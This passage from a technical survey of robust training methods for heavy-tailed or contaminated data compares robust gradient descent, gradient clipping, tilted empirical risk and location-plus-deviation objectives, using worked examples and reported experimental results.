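Ordinary backpropagation returns the sum of the examples' gradients without producing each one separately. That is enough for the M-location, because its weights depend only on the losses. The coordinate-wise method needs each example's gradient, which means a billion numbers per step with a million parameters and 1000 examples. The geometric median needs only the block averages, so 25 gradients are enough for δ = 0.001, but computing it means solving a d-dimensional problem at every step.

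Holland and Ikeda tested two shortcuts for robust gradient descent, minibatches of 5 to 20 examples and robust estimates for only 100 randomly chosen coordinates per step. They ran logistic regression on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and protein data, giving each method the same budget of gradient computations. Robust gradient descent roughly matched SGD and variance-reduced SGD on the two image sets. It did clearly better only on the protein data, which had 2000 training examples and 74 parameters.

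### Direct comparisons

Holland and Ikeda also compared their method with minimising the M-location, the objective of Brownlees and colleagues. Each method had to minimise a quadratic risk with 2 to 64 parameters, using 500 observations of the risk with Gaussian or log-normal noise. They ran robust gradient descent for 25 steps and minimised the M-location with a general-purpose conjugate gradient routine that allows up to 200 iterations per parameter. Both methods started from the same random point.

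In low dimensions and under Gaussian noise, the two methods performed similarly. With more parameters and log-normal noise, robust gradient descent reached a much lower excess risk in much less time. Holland and Ikeda present these results only as plots. They acknowledge that there are other ways to minimise the M-location, and part of the gap could come from the optimiser, which can stop at a poor local minimum.

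The log-normal noise in most of their simulations may explain another part. Its kurtosis is about 230,000, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Kurtosis determines the variance of the squared errors, so the losses that the M-location combines in this test are extremely heavy-tailed, while the gradients have much lighter tails. Using absolute error for the regression would have removed most of this difference.

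As usual, these methods beat ordinary training mainly when the noise is heavy-tailed. Holland and Ikeda averaged over 250 trials and found almost no difference from ordinary gradient descent under Gaussian noise and a clear advantage under log-normal noise. Prasad and colleagues fitted regressions with 128 coefficients and Pareto noise. On average over 20 repetitions, their method recovered the coefficients better than least squares, ridge regression, the lasso and two earlier robust methods, even with 12 times as many examples as coefficients. The advantage shrank as the tail exponent rose, which makes the tails lighter. Prasad and colleagues did not test the M-location because, they said, Brownlees and colleagues gave no practical algorithm for it.

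### Choosing among several ordinary runs

Holland's 2020 paper proposes a cheaper method that uses a robust estimate only once, after training. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set aside half of the data for validation and split the other half into k parts.
2. Run ordinary SGD once through each part, which gives k candidate models.
3. Compute a robust estimate of each candidate's risk on the validation data, for example a Catoni-type M-location, and keep the candidate with the smallest estimate.

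The first two steps only need to produce one good candidate. By Markov's inequality, a single run's excess risk exceeds e times its expected value with probability at most 1/e. The runs are independent, so all k exceed this bound with probability at most e^(−k), or about 0.00005 for k = 10. The third step then ranks a short list of fixed models, which is the easiest case for the M-location because it requires no gradient of θ̂, no minimisation over h and no chaining.

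For δ = 0.001, Holland's formula sets k = 10, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The excess risk is of order

√(log(1/δ)/n)·(σ_L + Δ·σ_G),

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. Here σ_L² bounds the variance of the losses, σ_G² bounds the total variance of the gradient vector, and Δ is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters. The risk must be smooth, and this version of the theorem also assumes convex losses, but not strong convexity. Holland emphasises that d does not appear in the bound. It can still enter through σ_G, since a vector with more coordinates usually has a larger total variance.

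In the simulations, Holland used 2500 examples, up to 1024 parameters, and a risk that was almost flat in half of the directions. The selection method was limited to two passes through the data, while the robust gradient methods computed 100 gradients per example. Over 250 trials, the selection method performed nearly as well as the robust gradient methods under log-normal noise, in a small fraction of the time. Under Gaussian noise, the results after a single pass of training could still be improved.

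With k = 10, splitting the data leaves each run only a twentieth of the sample to learn from. Reusing the training data for validation does not solve this problem. When Holland scored each candidate on the other runs' training data instead of a separate half, the method did about as well under Gaussian noise but far worse under log-normal noise.

A related algorithm merges the k candidates by taking the geometric median of their parameters. It works for strongly convex risks, where good models must lie close together, and it matched or nearly matched ordinary SGD in logistic regression on six public datasets. But its accuracy fell to chance when Holland added one hidden layer of ten units. Two networks can make similar predictions with very different parameters, so a point between them need not be a good network. Selection by robust validation kept working on networks with up to three hidden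 layers. Its accuracy was slightly below that of a single SGD run on all the data, but the runs can proceed in parallel.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to the robust estimate. When Prasad and colleagues tuned their own method on held-out data with heavy-tailed noise, selecting models by the plain average loss and by median of means gave models of similar quality. Having a separate validation set may matter more than how one averages the losses on it.

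### Gradient clipping

Practitioners have a simpler tool for extreme gradients. Gradient clipping replaces a gradient g by

g·min(1, λ/‖g‖),

where λ is a threshold and ‖g‖ is the length of g. It leaves short gradients alone and shortens long ones to length λ. In one dimension this is Huber's ψ with scale λ, centred at zero, so clipping treats gradients as truncation treats losses.

Truncating around a fixed centre of zero does less harm to gradients than to losses. The bias depends on the second moment, which is the variance plus the squared mean. The mean gradient is zero at the minimum of the risk, so zero is about the right centre near a good model, but the mean loss is zero only if the model makes no errors.

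The usual threshold in theory also resembles Catoni's scale. Fatkhullin and colleagues note that if the gradients have a finite moment of order p, the typical threshold for convex problems grows as t^(1/p) with the step number t. For p = 2 that is √t, and Catoni's b similarly grows as √n.

People often clip the gradient of a whole minibatch rather than each example's gradient. This limits the length of the step but cannot correct its direction. Suppose a model has one parameter. Nine examples have a loss of 1 and a gradient of 2, and the tenth has a loss of 101 and a gradient of −20.1. The table shows the gradient each method would use, with Huber's ψ and a scale or threshold of 5 throughout.

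| Method | Gradient estimate | After adding 100 to every loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Average gradient, then clipped | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Each example's gradient clipped, then averaged | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Coordinate-wise M-estimate | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Geometric median of five block averages | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Capped losses | 1.80 | 0 |
| Implicit gradient of the M-location | 2.00 | 2.00 |

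The positive values are right if the tenth example is a fluke. But if one data point in ten really behaves like this, the expected gradient is −0.21 and all the robust methods step in the wrong direction. As when estimating a single mean, a scale that grows with the sample size protects against this.

None of the simulations on heavy-tailed data by Holland, by Holland and Ikeda, or by Prasad and colleagues included clipping as a baseline. This is a significant gap because clipping is far easier to add to an existing training programme than any of the methods they tested.

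### When plain SGD is enough

Clipping may also be unnecessary. Fatkhullin and colleagues show that SGD converges on strongly convex problems at the best possible rate, even when the gradient noise has infinite variance, if one measures progress by the expected value of (excess risk)^(p/2). The step size is the classical 2/(μt), where μ is the curvature, so the user does not need to know p. Clipping bounds the expected excess risk itself, but its threshold depends on p. A common argument that SGD fails under such noise uses an example in which SGD takes one step from the minimum of x²/2. The expected loss is then infinite because it involves the expected square of the noise. Fatkhullin and colleagues consider this example fairly artificial, because the loss is finite in every run.

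The adaptive methods have an advantage over SGD in two situations. One is non-convex training, which includes training neural networks. The number of samples needed to bring the gradient norm down to ε grows as ε^(−2p/(p−1)) with SGD and as ε^(−(3p−2)/(p−1)) with clipping or normalisation. The rates are the same at p = 2. At p = 1.5, halving ε takes 64 times as many samples with SGD and 32 times as many with the adaptive methods. At p = 1.2, the figures are 4096 and 256.

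The other is the need for a low probability of failure. For convex problems with p below 2, Fatkhullin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed by any method that combines the observed gradients with coefficients fixed in advance, including SGD and standard momentum. For some problems with p = 1.5, these methods need almost 100 times as many samples to cut the failure probability δ by a factor of ten. With clipping, the number of samples grows only as a power of log(1/δ).

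## Objectives that merge the two levels into one

Training on an M-location has two levels because θ̂(h) usually has no formula. Two changes to the training objective merge the levels while keeping a location in it. One is to choose an influence function whose estimating equation has an explicit solution. The other is to minimise the optimal value of an inner problem instead of its minimiser, as conditional value-at-risk does, so that a single run of gradient descent can update h and θ together.

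### Tilted risk

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, train on

T(h) = (1/t)·log( (1/n)·[exp(t·L_1(h)) + … + exp(t·L_n(h))] ),

where t is a number called the tilt. As t approaches 0, T(h) approaches the average loss. A positive tilt emphasises large losses, and T(h) tends to the largest loss as t grows. A negative tilt suppresses large losses, and T(h) tends to the smallest loss as t falls. Only negative tilts make training robust to extreme losses.

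T(h) is an M-location with a closed form. If θ = T(h), the definition rearranges to the condition that the average of exp(t(L_i − θ)) equals 1. Subtracting 1 from each term and dividing by t gives

ψ(L_1 − θ) + … + ψ(L_n − θ) = 0, with ψ(u) = (exp(tu) − 1)/t.

This ψ always increases, so the solution is unique. For negative t, a loss above θ contributes at most 1/|t| to the estimating equation, so 1/|t| plays the role of the scale b. For nine losses of 1 and one loss of 101, the tilted risk at t = −1 is 1 − log 0.9, or about 1.105. At t = −0.2, which corresponds to b = 5, it is 1.53, close to the 1.56 that Huber's ψ gives.

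The gradient of T(h) is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(t·L_i). For a fixed negative t, minimising T(h) is equivalent to minimising the average of

(1 − exp(−|t|·L_i))/|t|,

because the logarithm preserves the order of the models. Tilted training is therefore a form of truncated-loss training. With cross-entropy and t = −1, it has the same minimisers as the loss 1 − p from the previous section, where p is the probability of the labelled class. The logarithm does improve the optimisation, because it makes the weights sum to 1. An untrained classifier therefore avoids the tiny starting weights of the loss 1 − p. Adding 100 to every loss leaves the tilted gradient unchanged.

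### What a negative tilt targets

The tilted ψ limits the pull of losses above θ, but the pull of losses below θ grows exponentially with their distance from θ. For example, nine losses of 10 and one loss of 0 have a mean of 9 and a Huber M-location of 9.89 with b = 1. Their tilted risk with t = −1 is 2.30, and the loss of 0 gets 99.96 percent of the weight in the gradient. An example that the model happens to fit early in training can therefore dominate the updates.

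The tilted risk is also biased even when the data is symmetric. For small t it is approximately

(average loss) + (t/2)·(variance of the losses),

and for Gaussian losses this formula is exact. A negative tilt therefore subtracts variance, and of two models with the same risk it prefers the more erratic one. Catoni's condition rules out this ψ because it bends away from a straight line too quickly near zero. For losses from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the tilted risk with t = −2 converges to 0.55, while Huber's estimator with b = 1.345 converges to 0.89.

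The tilt must shrink as the sample grows if the target is the expected loss. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) proves this for non-negative losses with E[L^p] ≤ κ^p, where p is between 1 and 2. The tilted risk of the whole distribution is then below the expected loss by at most |t|^(p−1)·κ^p. For a finite list of models, with |t| of order n^(−1/p), the excess risk shrinks at the rate n^(−(p−1)/p), the same as for the M-location. With finite variance (p = 2), 1/|t| is of order √n, like Catoni's b.

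Even so, the asymmetric ψ can rank models wrongly. With b = 191, Catoni's widest ψ correctly ranked model C, which has a rare loss of 1000, behind a model with a constant loss of 1. With t = −1/191, the tilted risk of C is 0.995, which still wrongly puts C slightly ahead.

### Optimising the tilted risk

Although T(h) has a closed form, it can be non-convex in h because it is a concave function of the losses when t is negative. In the example with losses 10h, 0 and 10 − 10h, setting t = −1 gives T(h) = 0.41 at h = 0 and h = 1 but 1.09 at h = 1/2. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) note in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* that the objective can have spurious local minima even when every loss is strongly convex. They start with ordinary training (t = 0) and lower t gradually, following the solution as it moves. They prove that, for negative t, gradient descent reaches a point with a small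 gradient at a rate that does not depend on t, though that point may be a poor local minimum.

As with any M-location, the tilted risk of a minibatch of one is just the loss. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) reports that tilting loses its benefits in the online setting, and proposes a modified objective that keeps the effect of t. Li and colleagues' stochastic algorithm keeps a running estimate of the tilted risk and weights each example by exp(t(L_i − estimate)). An error in the estimate multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so it changes the length of the step but not its direction. In their case studies, the solvers took at most two to three times as long as ERM.

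### Tilted training on contaminated data

The experiments in the 2020 paper test contamination rather than heavy tails. The regression task was to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds, with a fraction of the targets replaced by random values. The classification task used CIFAR-10 images with a fraction of the labels corrupted. Both experiments used t = −2 and measured performance on clean test data. The table gives the root mean square error for regression and the accuracy for classification.

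| Method | Error, 20% noise | Error, 40% | Error, 80% | Accuracy, 20% noise | Accuracy, 40% | Accuracy, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 | 77.5% | 71.9% | 28.4% |
| Huber loss | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 | – | – | – |
| Consistent robust regression | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 | – | – | – |
| Generalised cross-entropy | – | – | – | 80.5% | 75.0% | 43.3% |
| Tilted risk | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 | 79.5% | 76.8% | 45.5% |
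| ERM on the clean examples only | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 82.8% | 82.0% | 79.2% |

The regression results at 40 and 80 percent noise are impressive, but they depend on the noise being random. Li and colleagues found that tilted training can fit the outliers when they are large and numerous and follow their own pattern. The comparison with generalised cross-entropy is less informative than it looks because that loss, (1 − p^q)/q, has the same minimisers as the tilted risk with t = −q. The differences therefore come from the choice of parameter and the optimiser.

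Aminian and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to 1000 examples plus Gaussian or Pareto outliers. They chose the tilt by minimising an error bound that includes the distance between the training and test distributions. With Gaussian outliers equal to 35 percent of the training set, the risk on clean data was 0.30 for ERM, 0.20 for the chosen tilt and 0.16 for the best tilt in a grid search. With Pareto outliers the gains were at most 0.02, since ERM's risk was never above 0.03. The results average only three runs.

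The same formula appears in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), which applies it to weighted rewards with heavy tails.

### Location plus deviation

The second approach changes the outer objective. Holland's 2020 paper defines the risk of a model as the minimum over θ of

θ + (η/n)·[ρ((L_1 − θ)/b) + … + ρ((L_n − θ)/b)],

with ρ(u) = u·arctan(u) − ½·log(1 + u²) and a weight η > 2b/π. Below that limit, the expression falls without end as θ decreases. This ρ is roughly quadratic near zero and roughly linear far away, and its derivative is arctan(u).

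Because the risk is itself a minimum over θ, minimising over h and θ together minimises the risk. The added term θ also prevents the earlier failure, in which the joint objective gave a lower value to three losses of 100 than to losses of 1, 2 and 3. With b = 5 and η = 50, the values for the two models are now about 99.7 and 2.4. Each example contributes its own term, so a minibatch of any size gives an unbiased gradient. In practice, only the loss in the training program changes, from L to θ + η·ρ((L − θ)/b).

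The best θ makes the average of arctan((L_i − θ)/b) equal to b/η, whereas the M-location makes it zero. The best θ therefore lies below the M-location, and the gap shrinks to zero as η grows.

### Why extreme losses keep their weight

The gradient of the M-location weights each example by the slope of the pull, ψ′, while the gradient of the merged objective weights it by the pull itself, ρ′. The table compares these weights at several distances from θ, before any common rescaling.

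| Objective | b below θ | At θ | b above | 3b above | 10b above | 100b above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-location, ψ = arctan | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Tilted risk, b = 1/\|t\| | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.050 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| Location plus deviation, ρ′ = arctan | −0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.56 |

The merged weight levels off for extreme losses but does not fall toward zero. Below θ it is negative, so gradient descent raises the loss of examples that the model already fits well. This improves the objective by reducing the deviation, but it makes the model worse on those examples.

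No choice of b or η fixes this. At the best θ, the merged weights sum to 1 after rescaling. If ρ is convex, ρ′ never decreases, so the largest loss has the largest weight, which must be at least the average, 1/n. The most extreme example therefore gets at least as much weight as in ordinary training. This is another form of the earlier result that a convex function of the losses cannot stop responding to an extreme one.

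The next table shows how each objective divides the gradient weight among nine losses of 1 and one loss of 101. The scale is 5 for objectives that have one. The table includes the modified Sun-Huber objective, described below.

| Objective | Loss of 101 | Each loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10% | 10% |
| M-location, Huber's ψ | 0% | 11.1% |
| Tilted risk, t = −0.2 | 0% | 11.1% |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 40% | 6.7% |
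| Location plus deviation, η = 10 | 30% | 7.7% |
| Location plus deviation, η = 50 | 152% | −5.8% |
| Modified Sun-Huber, α = λ/5 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Mean plus half the variance | 910% | −90% |

The merged objectives are robust only compared with objectives that penalise variance. If the largest loss were 1001, its weight would be ten times larger under the mean plus half the variance, but would hardly change under the merged objectives.

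### The modified Sun-Huber objective

Holland's 2023 paper openly aims at something other than the expected loss. Its target is

(mean loss) + √λ·(standard deviation of the loss),

for heavy-tailed losses with finite variance. The sample version of this target is very sensitive to extremes, so the paper adapts Sun's joint estimate of location and scale and minimises

C(h, θ, b) = αθ + βb + (λb/n)·[ρ((L_1 − θ)/b) + … + ρ((L_n − θ)/b)]

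over the model, the location and the scale together, with ρ(x) = √(x² + 1) − 1. The weight of an example is proportional to (L_i − θ)/√((L_i − θ)² + b²), which levels off at 1 and is negative below θ.

When β is small, the best b is large, and b·ρ(D/b) is close to D²/(2b) for a loss at distance D from θ. Minimising βb + λ·E[(L − θ)²]/(2b) over b gives √(2βλ·E[(L − θ)²]), a multiple of the root mean square distance from θ. Holland proves a corresponding limit. If α/√β tends to a constant α₀ as β approaches 0, the minimum over b, divided by √β, ends up between

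α₀θ + ½·√(λ·E[(L − θ)²]) and α₀θ + 4·√(λ·E[(L − θ)²]).

Minimising the approximation over θ as well gives

α·(mean) + √(2βλ − α²)·(standard deviation),

provided α² < 2βλ.

The user chooses λ, and the other parameters depend on the sample size, with β = β₀/√n and α = β, where β₀ is small enough that β < λ. Making α shrink faster than √β moves the best θ towards the mean loss. Sun's theory for estimating a mean would suggest β of order 1/n, but Holland considers that precision unnecessary because the optimisation converges slowly.

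This rule weights the standard deviation heavily. With Holland's choices of λ = log(n)/√n and β₀ = 0.9, the approximation is the mean plus 3.0 standard deviations at n = 100 and plus 4.4 at n = 10,000. In the stated target, √λ is only 0.68 and 0.30 at those sample sizes.

A penalty this large can rank a worse model above a better one. The earlier ten-class classifier, which ignores its input and guesses uniformly, has a loss of 2.30 on every example. A model with a loss of 0 on half of 100 examples and 2 on the other half does better on every example, but its objective, divided by α, is 3.79, compared with 2.30 for the uniform classifier.

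### What theory guarantees for joint training

The 2020 objective may not be convex in the model's parameters, but Holland proves a guarantee based on weak convexity. A function is weakly convex if adding a large enough multiple of the squared distance from the origin makes it convex. The objective has this property with a smooth loss and the arctan deviation, because the slope of ρ is bounded.

The algorithm runs ordinary SGD on h and θ together and returns a randomly chosen iterate. If the losses and gradients have finite second moments, on the order of ε^(−4) samples are enough for this iterate to be close, in expectation, to a point where the slope of the objective is at most ε, as in standard theory for smooth non-convex problems. The result allows heavy-tailed losses without gradient clipping, but like the guarantees for the bi-level algorithms, it concerns stationary points and does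 not bound the excess risk.

Holland proves that the modified Sun-Huber objective is neither convex nor smooth in general, and leaves the analysis of specific optimisers to future work.

### Experiments with the merged objectives

The 2020 paper begins with a loss that mixes two random variables, h·W + (1 − h)·N. W is widely spread with a mean of about 0.8, and N is tightly concentrated around 2. With the quadratic deviation, the preferred mixture depends on η. For η = 128, the largest value tested, a direct calculation gives a best h of 0.04 and an expected loss of 1.95, more than twice that of W alone. The test confirms that the objective accepts a higher expected loss to make the loss more predictable.

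Holland trained multi-class logistic regression on four real datasets, including a balanced set of handwritten characters, with ten random splits of each. Compared with ERM, the new objective gave much more concentrated test losses and a lower classification error, particularly for moderately large b, even though the method does not target classification error. However, the datasets were not chosen for heavy tails, and ERM was the only baseline.

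The 2023 paper adds conditional value-at-risk and χ²-DRO, which minimises the worst average loss over all distributions close to the sample. The simulated data consisted of 100 points in the plane, one of which Holland multiplied by −10. After 15,000 steps of gradient descent on a linear classifier, the modified Sun-Huber objective reached a mean plus standard deviation no higher than any competitor's. It also had a good error rate, but it converged more slowly.

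For the real-data test, Holland trained linear classifiers on the adult, australian, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST datasets in five trials of 30 passes through the data, with minibatches of 32. On three of the four datasets, the method's test value of the mean plus standard deviation was far lower than ERM's, and the method matched or beat the best settings of the other two methods. It did worse on Fashion-MNIST until Holland tuned α and β more finely.

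ERM predictably scores poorly on this criterion because it is not designed to reduce the standard deviation. Conditional value-at-risk and χ²-DRO are fairer baselines, and the results against them show that capping the weights helps when the goal is a small mean plus standard deviation. These results do not show that the method lowers the expected loss under heavy tails.

### Two-sided deviations with adjustable tails

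Holland (2022), in *Flexible risk design using bi-directional dispersion*, generalises the 2020 objective to

ηθ + (1/n)·[ρ((L_1 − θ)/b) + … + ρ((L_n − θ)/b)],

where ρ comes from a family with a shape parameter a. At a = 2, ρ(x) is x²/2. At a = 1 it is √(x² + 1) − 1, at a = 0 it is log(1 + x²/2), and as a falls towards −∞ it approaches 1 − exp(−x²/2). For a below 1, the weight ρ′ does fade. At a = 0, it is 0.67 for a loss b above θ, 0.20 at 10b and 0.02 at 100b.

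But θ cannot adapt with these shapes. If a < 1 and η > 0, lowering θ reduces the first term by more than it increases the deviations, so the minimum is −∞. Minimising over θ therefore requires a ≥ 1, which makes ρ convex and gives the largest loss at least its ordinary weight. If a < 1, the user has to fix θ in advance, and training then pulls every loss towards θ, including losses already below it.

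For a fixed θ and a ≤ 0, Holland proves that SGD with momentum and normalised steps reduces the average gradient norm at the rate T^(−1/4) over T steps, with high probability and without clipping. The theorem requires the weighted gradient ρ′·∇L to be bounded. Holland claims that squared and logistic losses satisfy this whenever the inputs have a finite second moment, but that seems too strong. With the logistic loss at w = 0, every example has the same loss and therefore the same weight, so the weighting cannot bound a heavy-tailed gradient. Bounded inputs avoid this problem.

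When θ is minimised and a ≥ 1, Holland also bounds the expected loss of the chosen model. The bound includes the largest error of the plain average loss for any model in the class, which a robust objective is meant to avoid. It also includes the deviation of the best model divided by η. A small η brings θ close to the M-location but makes this term larger.

Holland tested the fixed-θ version on a small dataset of Belgian phone calls that contains gross outliers, with θ and b set to the median of the initial losses. As the parameter a varied, the fitted line moved smoothly from ignoring the outliers to following them, even after Holland made one point far more extreme. Conditional value-at-risk and χ²-DRO were always at least as sensitive to the outliers as least squares. The line fitted with the tilted risk jumped between two extremes, even with 20 tilts between −0.025 and 0.025. Holland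 also shows a starting point from which the median rule makes gradient descent stall.

A second test used 500 points with 5 percent of the labels flipped and 95 percent of the points in one class. The new objective reached a lower and more stable training error than conditional value-at-risk, tilted risk and χ²-DRO, and kept the classifier's parameters smaller. For each method, Holland picked the setting with the lowest final training error.

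On larger and cleaner datasets, including handwritten characters and forest cover types, Holland minimised over θ with η = 1 and b = 0.99. As a increased from 1 to 2, the test losses moved smoothly from those of ERM to those of a mean-variance objective. The results at a = 1 are close to ERM's because the best θ makes the average of ρ′ equal to ηb = 0.99, so θ lies far below nearly all the losses and every example gets almost the same weight.

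Later work goes further in shaping the whole distribution of losses. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) compares one-sided criteria with two-sided "loss-restraining" ones. *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* (2024) aims for a small loss on every subgroup. Its method pulls losses towards a fixed threshold and puts extra emphasis on the largest ones, because a subgroup with few examples hardly affects an average deviation. It therefore amplifies the rare large losses that an M-estimator would discount.
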